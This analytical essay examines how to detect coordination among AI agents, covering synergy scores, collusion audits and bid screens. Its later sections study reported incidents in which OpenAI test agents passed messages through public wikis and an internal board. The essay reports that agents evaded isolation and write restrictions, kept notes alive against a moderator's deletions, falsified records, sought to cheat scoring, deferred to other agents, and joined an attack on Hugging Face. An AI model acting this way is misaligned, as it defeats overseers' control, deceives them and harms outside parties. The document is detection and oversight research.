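Suppose two agents each choose a high or a low price every day, and each one's choices look like coin tosses. On odd days the two prices always match, and on even days they always differ. Knowing both of today's prices is enough to predict whether tomorrow's will match, which is 1 bit of information, but knowing only one of them doesn't help. Researchers call information that is available only from the two prices together "synergy". If both agents instead alternate between high and low in step, either agent's price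 is enough to predict both agents' next prices, so the other's is redundant.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. The analyst needs a record of each agent's actions and picks a quantity V that describes the whole group. The score is

score = I(V now; V next) − sum over agents of I(agent's action now; V next).

The pair that matches on odd days scores 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when V records whether the prices match. The pair that alternates in step scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when V is the average price. A positive score is a sign of synergy, but a negative score doesn't rule synergy out, because redundancy can outweigh it.

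Riedl tried the test on groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposed a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low, and didn't know the size of the group or one another's guesses. If all ten respond to "too low" in the same way, the total overshoots, so they need to adjust by different amounts. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent also had a persona, and 200 in which agents with personas were also told to think about what the others might do. In the test, V was the group's error.

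Short records can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared each score with scores from scrambled versions of the same record. One method shuffled which agent had made which guess. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which kept the agent's own pattern of guesses but broke its alignment with the others.

Only about 3.5 percent of the groups were individually significant at the 5 percent level, which is fewer than chance alone should produce. But when Riedl pooled all the groups, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. This can happen if many groups score slightly above their scrambled versions and few score far above them. An outsider who studies a deployed network has one group rather than 600, and on these figures the test would be unlikely to give a significant result.

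A positive synergy score does not mean that the group is making progress towards its goal. After a correction for bias, the evidence for synergy was strongest in the plain groups and weakest in those whose agents thought about each other, yet all three kinds of group solved the game about equally often. A separate measure tested how well any three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error. It was near zero in the plain and persona groups and clearly positive only in the groups whose agents thought about each other. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups that had both did better.

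The test depends on the scrambled records fairly representing what unconnected agents would do. Even when they do, it doesn't show what caused the connection. In the odd-and-even example, a single script could toss a coin for the first agent and tell the second to match it or not according to the date. The score would still be 1, though neither agent is adjusting to anything. Riedl notes that simple trial-and-error learners can also produce such structure, as can some forms of contagion, such as when an agent repeats a claim only after two of its neighbours have done so.

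The test can also miss joint steering. Four sellers whose prices never move from 2.00 score zero, because a constant carries no information. If they raise and lower their prices together, they score below zero. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) makes the general point that clones that behave identically can supply only redundant information. Copies of a model that coordinate by relying on their similarity would therefore look like the opposite of a coordinated group.

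Riedl and Rosas also stress that the theory leaves researchers to decide what counts as a part, which group outcome to predict and how far ahead to look. Their preferred way of separating synergy from redundancy becomes unworkable with six or more agents, so researchers usually examine pairs or triples and average the results. With so many choices, an analyst who makes them after seeing the data could probably find synergy somewhere.

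### Did a seller pass up profit?

In markets, an auditor can instead measure a seller's regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, given the same customers and the same prices from rivals. If a seller earned 400 over 100 periods and the best single price would have earned 460, the average regret is (460 − 400) / 100 = 0.6 per period.

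Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, base their audit on a stricter version, called calibrated regret, which allows a separate replacement for each price the seller used. Suppose the seller charged 5 in half the periods and 8 in the rest. If the best replacement for 5 would have raised earnings in those periods from 150 to 190, and the best replacement for 8 would have raised them from 250 to 290, the total would have been 480. The calibrated regret is (480 − 400) / 100 = 0.8. Over T periods, the formula is

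calibrated regret = (1 / T) × sum over each price p charged of the largest gain from replacing p with another price.

The stricter version matters when a seller knows something about its customers. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, a rival always charges 0.66, and a seller with a unit cost of 0.10 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. On their assumptions about demand, this earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 from the best single price, so the ordinary measure shows no regret. But the seller would have earned 0.191 if it had undercut its rival by charging everyone else 0.60 instead of matching the 0.66, and the stricter version counts that missed gain as regret.

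The auditor needs each period's price and sales, the probabilities with which the program chose among prices, and a range of plausible costs. Sellers would normally have to log the probabilities themselves, so an outsider can't run the full audit on scraped prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, set out four steps:

1. Estimate sales at prices the seller didn't charge. If a program had a 10 percent chance of charging 2.00 and sold 0.6 units when it did, the auditor enters 6 for that period and 0 for similar periods in which it charged something else. The average comes out right. For a price the program had no chance of charging, the auditor assumes sales as high as at the next lower price it might have charged.
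2. Calculate the calibrated regret from these estimates.
3. Repeat the calculation for every plausible cost and keep the lowest result.
4. Add a margin for error and compare the total with a threshold.

Low calibrated regret is meant to show that the seller did not keep giving up profit it could have made against its rivals' actual prices. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, prices settle into a pattern in which no seller could gain by replacing any price it charges with another. In the four-seller market from Lee's simulation, by contrast, a seller charging 2.05 could earn 0.14 more per round by cutting its price to 1.50, so its regret is at least 0.14. The calculation holds the rivals' prices fixed, so the seller cannot justify its higher price by fear of retaliation.

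All this assumes that the seller is trying to maximise profit and is good at it. A firm that has left its price at a default of 2.05 also has high regret, so it fails the audit even if it isn't coordinating with anyone. Hartline and colleagues accept such false alarms because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain and a profit-seeking firm has little reason to use a bad one. That is reasonable for a regulator who wants competitive prices, but a failed audit can't distinguish sellers that share a goal from sellers that neglect their prices.

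The audit can also pass sellers it should catch if the auditor allows too wide a range of costs. In the 2025 paper, two simple learning programs with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first program's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30, low enough to pass if the threshold is 0.006. The same problem arises in the four-seller market, where a price of 2.05 would be competitive if a unit cost about 1.74 instead of 1.00, so the auditor must rule out that cost before failing the sellers.

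The test also requires a lot of data. For a program that uses ten prices of at most 1, each with a probability of at least 5 percent, the researchers' formula guarantees 95 percent confidence at a tolerated regret of 0.05 only after about 290 million periods. Fewer may be enough in practice, and the researchers used a million in their simulation. But slow markets will never produce that many.

### High prices without threats

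*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) showed that competent sellers can keep prices high without threatening to punish anyone who undercuts them. Economists have usually assumed that such threats are necessary. In the paper's model, one seller deploys an algorithm that keeps its regret low. A second seller then draws its prices from a fixed probability distribution and never reacts to the first. Both can earn a substantial fraction of what a monopolist would.

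In a simplified version, one buyer arrives each period, buys from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 1.00. Supplying the product costs nothing. The second seller randomly charges 1.00 half the time and 0.50 the other half. If the first seller charges 0.49, it always makes the sale and earns 0.49. If it charges 0.99, it makes the sale half the time and earns 0.495 on average, so the first seller's learning algorithm settles on 0.99. The second seller makes its sales at 0.50 and earns 0.25 per period on average. Buyers pay about 0.75 on average, whereas ordinary competition would have driven the price almost to zero.

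The second seller could earn more for a while by charging 0.98, but the algorithm would learn to undercut that price, and prices would start to fall. The second seller therefore has a reason to keep the lottery, and the algorithm would gain nothing by changing its behaviour. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that the outcome is neither competitive nor collusive, because collusion requires both sellers to be complicit and the learner is only responding sensibly to the demand it faces. An audit of both sellers would catch the other seller, because it could have earned 0.98 per period instead of 0.25 against a rival that always charges 0.99, which gives it a regret of 0.73. An audit of the learner alone would find nothing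 wrong. Hartline concedes that a regulator may struggle to tell such a manipulator from a seller that prices naively.

I think Hartline is right about joint steering, at least as far as the programs go. The lottery never adjusts, so if the first firm replaced its learner with a program that always charged 0.49, the lottery would keep drawing 1.00 and 0.50 and sell nothing. If the lottery's designer would respond by designing a new one, then a person is steering, possibly without the other firm's knowledge.

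### Could any cost explain the bids?

Investigators of human cartels have long had to work without knowing firms' costs. Public procurement is a good place to study this problem because governments record every bid. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* that in Japanese auctions, where the lowest bid wins, losing bids were seldom close to the winning one, so the winners could have asked for more and still won.

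Suppose a firm bids 90 in each of 100 auctions and wins 30. If it would have won the same 30 with bids of 91, it gave up 30 in profit, whatever its costs. If the higher bids would have lost it one contract, its profit would have changed from 30 × (90 − c) to 29 × (91 − c), where c is the cost per contract. That is an increase only if c is above 61. Anyone who defends the lower bids as competitive then has to argue that c was 61 or less.

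In general, a competitive bid b must satisfy

D(b) × (b − c) ≥ D(b′) × (b′ − c) for every alternative bid b′,

where D is the chance of winning. The analyst estimates D from the recorded bids, checks the inequality for all plausible costs, and calculates what share of the auctions must have been uncompetitive to produce the data. The method of Chassang and colleagues allows costs and information to vary from one auction to the next in ways the analyst can't see.

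The inequality assumes that each firm maximises its profit in the current auction. If several competing firms use software that rounds every bid to a multiple of five, close losing bids will be missing and the firms will look like a cartel, even though the rounding caused the gap.

Another screen uses near-ties. A competitive firm that kept losing by a hair would shave its bids, so among very close bids, winning should be roughly a coin toss. Firms that just won should then resemble firms that just lost in every other respect:

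average of x among narrow winners ≈ average of x among narrow losers,

where x can be any characteristic, such as whether the firm held the previous contract. This avoids a common mistake. Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, point out that previous winners may keep winning because they are nearby or experienced, and that firms may take turns because a full order book raises their costs. Neither explains a sudden jump at the point where losing becomes winning.

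The test has been applied to auctions for school milk in Ohio in the 1980s, when dairies around Cincinnati had agreed to let each incumbent keep its school districts. Around Cincinnati, roughly 80 percent of narrow winners were incumbents, against about 20 percent of narrow losers. In the rest of the sample, the figures were about 50 and 43 percent, a difference too small to be evidence against competition. It's reassuring that the test detected the known cartel and did not flag the other dairies.

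This screen requires sealed bids. On an online marketplace, an agent that can see its rivals' offers before making its own may win every close contest by a cent. Narrow winners and narrow losers would then differ sharply, and the screen would flag an agent that was only competing hard.

Firms that know about a test may also learn to pass it. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, identified 242 Japanese construction firms whose bids failed a near-tie test, and sent a random subset a letter explaining the test and its result. Afterwards the test found nothing suspicious in those firms' bids, though it still flagged the firms that had received no letter. But bid levels hardly changed, more bids were too high to have any chance of winning, and a related test based on the firms' recent contracts still pointed to collusion. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude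 that the firms were hiding evidence of collusion.

This is closer to a demonstration of joint steering than any of the screens, because the firms kept the outcome and changed their method when someone made the old one risky, but showing this required an intervention. The experiment also suggests that agents that can search the web may need only a description of the test to avoid failing it. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) are less pessimistic about screening in general. They show that well-designed tests don't harm competitive industries and can make some forms of collusion unsustainable even when cartels adapt.

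### Which objective would explain the actions?

A regret audit measures how far a seller fell short of an assumed objective, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective from recorded behaviour. Hartline and colleagues already infer costs this way, taking the cost that gives a seller the lowest regret as the most plausible one. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning infers the objectives of several agents at once, accounting for how each agent's best action depends on the others.

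The analyst needs a record of what each agent did and could observe, and a model of what would have followed from other actions. For the four sellers, a simple version gives each one the objective

own profit + λ × rivals' total profit,

where λ is 0 for a purely self-interested seller and 1 for a single owner of all four firms. A seller at 2.05 that cut its price to 1.50 would gain 0.14 and cost its three rivals 0.12 each, or 0.36 in total. Keeping the price at 2.05 makes sense only if 0.14 − 0.36λ is zero or less, so λ must be at least 0.39. The seller appears to care about its rivals' profits.

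The conclusion depends on the seller being competent and expecting its rivals to stand still. A selfish seller will also stay at 2.05 if it expects a price war or if its cost is 1.74, and the analyst will wrongly infer a shared objective. This is the ambiguity between goals and competence again, with beliefs about rivals added. Changes in demand can help separate these explanations, which all fit a single steady price.

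### Which accounts act too much alike?

Researchers studying social platforms usually have no profits to measure, so they look for accounts that behave more alike than independent users would. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) first choose a trace that would be suspicious if many accounts shared it, such as the same images or posting times. They then link each account to its traces, connect accounts according to how much their traces overlap, drop the weak connections and look for clusters among the rest.

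Pacheco and colleagues measure overlap in several ways, one of which is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of traces two accounts share divided by the number of distinct traces they have between them. If two accounts each post ten images and six are the same, the coefficient is 6 / 14 = 0.43. In one case study, they found 7,879 Twitter accounts that had used the same account name as another account at a different time. In March 2017, 23 accounts used the same name within five days, perhaps to keep its persona alive and avoid suspension.

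Timing strengthens the evidence of coordination. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a search for accounts that had retweeted the same post within 10 seconds of its publication. Many people may share a link, but they are unlikely to keep doing so within seconds of one another by chance. If two accounts each post once an hour at a random moment, their posts will fall within 10 seconds of each other about once in 180 hours.

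The calculation assumes that accounts are independent unless they coordinate, which is a poor assumption for AI agents. Two agents scheduled to run on the hour will post within seconds of each other every time, even if they have never had any contact. If they also use the same model and read the same news, they may well write similar things. Popular content produces false alarms even among human accounts, so Pacheco and colleagues give less weight to common traces and recommend checking the clusters by hand.

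Some of the Moltbook evidence is of this kind. Li's four prolific accounts would stand out in any such search, whether one person had scripted them all or the agents had agreed on a plan.

A simulation by Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, suggests that these traces also reveal little about how agents coordinate. Ten agents had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary users. In some runs they knew only the goal, in others they also knew who their teammates were, and in others they met regularly to vote on a strategy. The agents coordinated almost as strongly when they only knew who their teammates were as when they held meetings. A cluster of accounts that amplify one another is therefore weak evidence of a plan, and a lack of planning messages doesn't show that the agents weren't working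 together.

### What a positive result can exclude

The table compares the tests against the five explanations for a pattern such as a steady high price: joint steering, an operator's direction, shared training, copying, and separate self-interest.

| Result | What it can exclude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Positive information score | Shared training or copying that only makes agents act identically | Joint steering, an operator's script, more complex copying, separate learning |
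| High regret at every plausible cost | Separate self-interest, if the seller is competent | The other four, and self-interest pursued badly |
| Low calibrated regret for every seller, with costs known | Any explanation that requires sellers to keep passing up profit, including price-fixing by joint steering or by operators | Competition, and likeness or copying that costs the sellers nothing |
| Bids that no plausible cost explains | Separate self-interest, if bids are sealed and bidders competent | The other four, and crude bidding software |
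| An inferred weight on rivals' profits | Separate self-interest, if the seller is competent, its cost is known and it expects no retaliation | The other four |
| Repeated matches in content and timing | Chance matches between independent accounts | All five |

The economic tests mostly reject competent self-interest but not the other explanations. None of the positive results rules out an operator. Running several tests helps less than one might hope, because high regret, uncompetitive bids and an inferred concern for rivals all rest on the assumption that the agents are competent, and one badly configured program could produce all three. None of these tests uses the copying model as its baseline, though an analyst could simulate copiers and run the same tests on them.

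Searching many networks can also produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose 10 of 1,000 markets are jointly steered, and a test flags 8 of them along with 5 percent of the rest. About 50 of the 58 flagged markets will be false alarms. Chassang and Kawai note that suspicious bids alone often don't justify legal action against human firms. For networks of agents, too, a flag is mainly a reason to obtain better records, starting with the logs of what each agent saw and when.

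## What do the logs of agents that found each other show?

Twice in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found ways to leave messages for one another, and both times outside researchers obtained unusually full records. The records of the first case, on small public wikis in May and June, include what each agent could have seen before it wrote. Those of the second, in July, include the agents' written reasoning. Copying can explain much of how the agents behaved on the wikis, but less of what happened in July, when agents gave one another different jobs and some put their own tasks at risk to inform the rest.

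### Notes on a public wiki

In the first case, each agent had to answer a question that required a number from a public statistics site. Typically 10 to 90 minutes later, it received a variation of the question, and this continued for five or six rounds. The test then destroyed the agent's workspace, and the agent kept no memory of what it had learned. Many agents had the same task at about the same time but were at different stages. An agent on its fourth question could write down the earlier questions and its answers, and an agent on its second could use them to prepare.

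*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers, made the episode public on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026. The researchers say the agents "colluded", meaning that they cooperated to gain an advantage in a way their developers didn't intend. They count the cooperation as unintended because the developers had tried to stop the agents from writing to the internet. This standard is looser than joint steering, because an agent can meet it by posting one answer, whatever it would have done if the wiki had gone offline.

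It isn't clear how so many agents came to the same obscure site. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests that the model may have learned about the wiki during training, so new agents could find it on their own. If so, shared training led the agents to the site before any of them had read another's notes. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had not publicly explained how or why its agents used outside sites as message boards.

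### How agents chose a page, a name and a wording

The wiki had no index, so a newcomer could look only at the page it was about to edit and a list of the latest edits across the site. The record preserves both, and *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses them to reconstruct what each agent could have seen. The paper compares this with the choices every agent had to make about where to write, what to call itself and how to word its message.

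Newcomer agents chose pages roughly in proportion to each page's share of recent edits. A page with 20 of the last 100 edits had about a one-in-five chance of being chosen. The fitted slope was 0.87, where 1 would be exact proportion. Recent edits mattered more than the number of earlier authors. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier authors, those with ten recent edits were about eight times as likely to be chosen as those with one. Among pages with similar numbers of recent edits, having a few earlier authors raised the chance about 2.3-fold, but having more, up to fifty, raised it no further.

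De Marzo and colleagues then simulated agents that only copy. With probability 0.26, a simulated agent creates a new page. Otherwise it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on that page. This puts the page back at the top of the list, making the next agent more likely to pick it. Some pages therefore attract many agents even though no agent prefers them.

| Accounts that wrote on the page | Share of pages in the record | Share of pages in the copying model |
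|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

This is a good result for the copying model, because the researchers took the 0.26 from how often the real agents created pages and did not tune it to fit these figures.

The agents built their names out of pieces, as in OpenAIResearchHelperMay08. If a fifth of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. The researchers compared the two sources of exposure and found a coefficient of 0.64 for names on the page where the agent first wrote and 0.37 for names in the recent list. In their second model, each newcomer assembles a name from three pieces, copying each piece from a recent name with probability 0.93 and inventing a new one with probability 0.07.

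The second model produces 252 different pieces, against 256 in the record, and its most common piece appears 477 times, against 432. These close matches are less impressive because the researchers chose the 7 percent rate to produce them. The number of different pieces follows almost directly from the rate, since 1,201 names × 3 pieces × 0.07 = 252. The model also reproduces how frequencies fall off between the most common pieces and the rarest, which is more informative.

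De Marzo and colleagues also examined wording, using 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. Again, agents mostly followed what they could see, with a slope of 0.94 for terms coined on the wiki, 0.86 for habits such as capitalisation and 0.79 for near-synonyms. In 348 cases, one form was more common on the page while the other was more common in recent use elsewhere on the site. The agent followed the page in 72 percent of these cases.

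The third model expresses this as

chance of writing form A = a + (1 − a − b) × (share of A among the visible uses),

where a is the chance of writing A when only B is visible, and b is the chance of writing B when only A is visible. These two rates measure habit, or what the model would have written whatever it saw. For typographic habits they add up to 0.28 on average. If each is 0.14, an agent on a page that uses only form A still writes B 14 percent of the time. For coined terms the two rates add up to only 0.09, as one would expect if agents had to see a term before they could use it. The formula thus separates copying from shared training, much as the model of opinion change by Brockers and colleagues separated influence from built-in opinion.

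The paper describes each of its three models as having a single free parameter, but this model has two fitted rates for every pair of forms. It does reproduce a pattern the researchers did not fit directly. Two uses on the same page agreed more often than two uses on different pages, by 19 percentage points in the record and 15 in the simulation.

### Could the agents have been choosing on purpose?

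Agents could choose pages in proportion to their visibility without copying one another. Suppose a fifth of the agents at some moment have a question about cancer statistics, and each agent goes straight to the page about its own question. The cancer statistics page will fill about a fifth of the recent list and attract about a fifth of newcomers, even though no agent is copying. The page analysis doesn't account for which question each agent had, so it can't distinguish this from copying. Shared questions could also explain some of the names. De Marzo and colleagues describe "OECD" as a passing fashion among names on 20 June, but the OECD was also a source of test questions.

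The wording is better evidence of copying, because nothing in an agent's question would lead it to write "R4" rather than "#4". Even so, the estimate of how often agents followed the page is probably less precise than reported. The researchers give a 95 percent interval of 67 to 77 percent, which is about what one would calculate for 348 independent cases, but agents that read the same pages are not independent. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another analysis of the wiki data, had to correct its statistical test for this kind of dependence.

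De Marzo and colleagues also note that they measured exposure, not attention, because the logs don't record what an agent read. Account names don't correspond exactly to agents either, since an agent could rename itself halfway through and different agents sometimes used the same generic name. The researchers used only the first choice made under each name, and they argue that renaming can only weaken the copying they measured.

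### Why did agents post answers at all?

The copying models assume that an agent has already decided to write. In the page model, each simulated agent makes as many edits as the corresponding real agent. The models can therefore explain why a note appeared on a particular page and used the term "R4", but not why the agent left a note that could help others.

Self-interest does not explain well why the agents posted. An agent gained nothing directly by publishing an answer it had already found, and it could read the others' notes without posting any of its own.

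Some agents might also post because they see that others have. *More than Independent* (2026) tested this with a quiz modelled on the incident. Copies of one model answered the same questions, but each copy's private notes held only some of the answers, and all of them could write on a shared wiki. Copies colluded more often when they saw what other copies had done. The first agent to post has nobody to copy, but it might post out of a trained habit of helping or because it expects copies of itself to do the same.

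Many of the edits weren't answers. On the evening of 18 June, 753 accounts posted links to a government data set. De Marzo and colleagues excluded these agents, which they say had no rounds, no deadlines and no fellow agents on the same task to help. More than half of the agents' edits in the released data came from accounts that never wrote on a page about a test question.

The best evidence of purpose on the wiki is how the agents responded when a human moderator started deleting pages. According to Willison, the agents noticed on 19 June that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They started making backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ", and one posted a notice about where to look if a page vanished. Agents that only imitated what they saw could have spread these backups but wouldn't have made the first one, so at least one agent was working around the deletions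 to let others keep using the notes.

The obstacle was small, however. Only 292 of 4,024 pages had disappeared and not come back when the agents' activity stopped on 22 June. OpenAI probably caused the activity to stop, so little can be inferred from its end about how the agents would have handled a harder obstacle. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's own network first appeared on the wiki on 21 June.

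A few purposeful agents could make a population of copiers look purposeful. De Marzo and colleagues point out that whoever wrote first, or wrote while the wiki was quiet, could set the convention for later writers. If one agent posts answers in order to help and a thousand imitate it, the site fills with helpful answers even though only one agent meant to help. An observer would need to see what the imitators did when helping required something they had not seen before to distinguish this case from a thousand agents with the same aim.

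### Why the counts differ

Published counts of the agents' posts range from under 4,000 to about 18,000, mostly because they cover different things.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 18,000 posts | Every site in the original report |
| About 17,000 posts | DSEwiki, the main German wiki |
| 14,591 edits | Saved page versions since 1 May on four wikis, in the released data |
| 13,661 edits | The same, without accounts flagged as human or edits with no username |
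| 5,929 edits | Accounts that wrote at least once on a page about a test question |
| 3,807 edits | Those accounts' edits on such pages |

The first two figures come from the original report, as given by collusion.wiki and SiliconANGLE, and the rest come from De Marzo and colleagues. Fortune (2026) gives a different figure, more than 15,000 edits. The largest wiki in the released data, presumably DSEwiki, has 13,372 saved versions, some 3,600 fewer than the number of posts reported for it, and this gap is hard to explain. The sites kept their data for different lengths of time, so some posts may be gone.

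The totals will probably keep changing. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported new finds from before and after the period the original report covered. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reported that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, though nobody has independently confirmed much of it or tied most of the new sites to a company.

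The choice of population had little effect on the copying analysis. When De Marzo and colleagues repeated it with all 3,099 account names instead of 1,201, agents followed the page over the recent list 74 percent of the time instead of 72. The choice would matter much more for a claim about cooperation, because the share of effort that agents spent on question-and-answer pages is above or below half depending on which edits are counted.

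### Division of labour in July

The July case involved a different test, and the wiki researchers think it probably involved a different group of agents. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on cybersecurity problems and meant to keep them isolated from each other. The agents got past this isolation and falsified some of their records. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

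*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main public source on how the agents collaborated. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI. The three spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used a shared message board. Some 95 percent of those involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

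The investigators count over 70,000 messages and files on the board. The raw data contain about 1.2 million entries because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Over a million entries were pieces of about 6,000 files, and roughly 63,000 were ordinary messages.

The main board began when an agent posted a short message asking for ideas. After several hours, the agent had concluded that its problem was impossible. It was probably right, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the problems in the set are impossible. Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

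Ten hours after that first message, a newcomer with the same problem but a much larger budget introduced itself. The first agent sent it a file of notes so that the newcomer could take over the research. The newcomer reasoned that it should delegate instead of trying to handle everything itself, and it sent hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with the newcomer.

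The coordinator told agents to take different parts of a problem and complained about duplicated effort. The agents must have used one another's messages to divide the work this way. Copying doesn't explain this well, because imitation makes agents do the same thing. Shared training alone doesn't either, since copies of a model that start from the same information would tend to choose the same part.

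Some agents also adjusted to one another without a coordinator. In one team, a shared file that agent B was responsible for disappeared while B was not responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated because the team had agreed that only B would write to that location. D looked up how long a teammate had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown to give others time to object, and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

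Such rules worked unevenly. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email an outside researcher. A second agent vetoed the idea as improper contact with a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

Agents also copied each other and invented the same things independently. On 9 July an agent created a directory where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later a different agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first attempt. Later that day a third agent inspected another's inbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention. Copying and independent invention would look alike in the price records and Moltbook posts, but here the agents' reasoning helped to distinguish them.

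*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) goes further and argues that the agents in both incidents formed a social network, with self-chosen identities, norms, governance, and collective action that involved individual sacrifice. Such collective action is the most important of these features for joint steering and the hardest to establish.

### What were the agents giving up?

Many agents ran what Wijk and colleagues call self-risking experiments, which could make an agent fail its own task but would give the others useful information. One agent agreed to run a test that might permanently crash it and promised to report back. Its transcript ends right after the test. The others waited ten minutes, concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

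The simplest reading of the logs is that the agents had similar tasks and needed the same information. Those with impossible problems all wanted to know how OpenAI would score their work, because they hoped to pass by cheating. An AI classifier that could assign each agent more than one motive examined 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. It tagged 97 as interested in the scoring and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. A shared need explains why the agents worked on the same things, but not why an agent would start an experiment whose result would arrive only after its own run had ended.

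Training to collaborate could fill this gap. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover whether this training caused the behaviour. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the incident, found that agents contacted others much more often when their instructions said that they had been trained to collaborate. This is weak evidence about the effect of training, as its authors acknowledge, because telling a model about its training is not the same as training it. Such training wouldn't rule out joint steering, and neither would an operator's instructions.

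Wijk and colleagues raise the possibility that agents also mistook requests from other agents for instructions, and one agent reasoned that it should "obey" the collective. Models trained to follow instructions might do what other agents asked on the board without caring about the outcome. But some agents delayed or negotiated, and one refused to take part in the attack because it considered the attack malicious.

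Another interpretation is that the volunteers had little to lose. Many believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing an answer in a way they expected the scoring to detect. They called such runs "poisoned". When one agent tried to postpone an experiment it had agreed to, another pressed it to go ahead, arguing that the first agent's run had no value left and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have given in. Another volunteer still had a very large budget but reasoned that its prospects were perhaps already close to zero.

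As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scoring did not include the check that the agents feared, so their runs weren't lost. But their motives depend on what they believed, even if they were wrong.

Agent 49903, by contrast, removed its experiment minutes before submitting its work. It had proposed one of these experiments and inspired several other agents to try it. As its own deadline approached, it prepared a more ambitious version, but it put the risk at more than 10 percent, perhaps more than 20, and decided the likely benefit was too small.

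A modest concern for the group could explain both the volunteers and agent 49903. Suppose an agent values passing its own test at 1 and the information an experiment would give the others at 0.05. If it estimates its chance of passing at 2 percent, and the experiment would destroy that chance, it gives up 0.02 in expected value by volunteering. That is less than 0.05, so it volunteers. If it estimates its chance at 90 percent, and the experiment carries a 20 percent risk of ruining the run, it would give up 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is more than 0.05, so it declines.

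The sacrifices therefore show that some agents put some weight on helping, or on doing as others asked, but not that the weight was large. The evidence would be stronger if an agent accepted a serious risk for the others while it thought it was likely to pass, but the clearest cases in the investigation are of agents that thought they had already lost.

### Two unplanned tests

Before the July board, agents had been leaving one another messages in the same internal system since at least 26 June. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and it restarted its experiments the next day. By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, agents were exchanging messages on a new board. About six hours later, an agent that didn't know about that board started another, which became the main one.

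The new agents can't have learned the practice from the old messages, so it most likely came from what the agents had in common: one model, similar training, hard or impossible problems and a shared system. Researchers at OpenAI told the investigators that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Laboratory work also suggests that agents need little encouragement to communicate this way. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents posted on a shared board when one line of the configuration listed it, but none of 70 did when the line listed something else. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents with shared storage can coordinate through it even if nobody tells them that it is shared.

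The return of messaging is less clearly joint steering, because the agents that lost their channel were largely gone, and new agents built another without knowing that anyone had closed the first. This looks more like a habit that reappears under similar conditions than a group defending its means of communication. The wipe was also not a clean natural experiment, because OpenAI carried it out in response to what the agents had been doing and restarted with new runs, so no comparable group kept its old messages.

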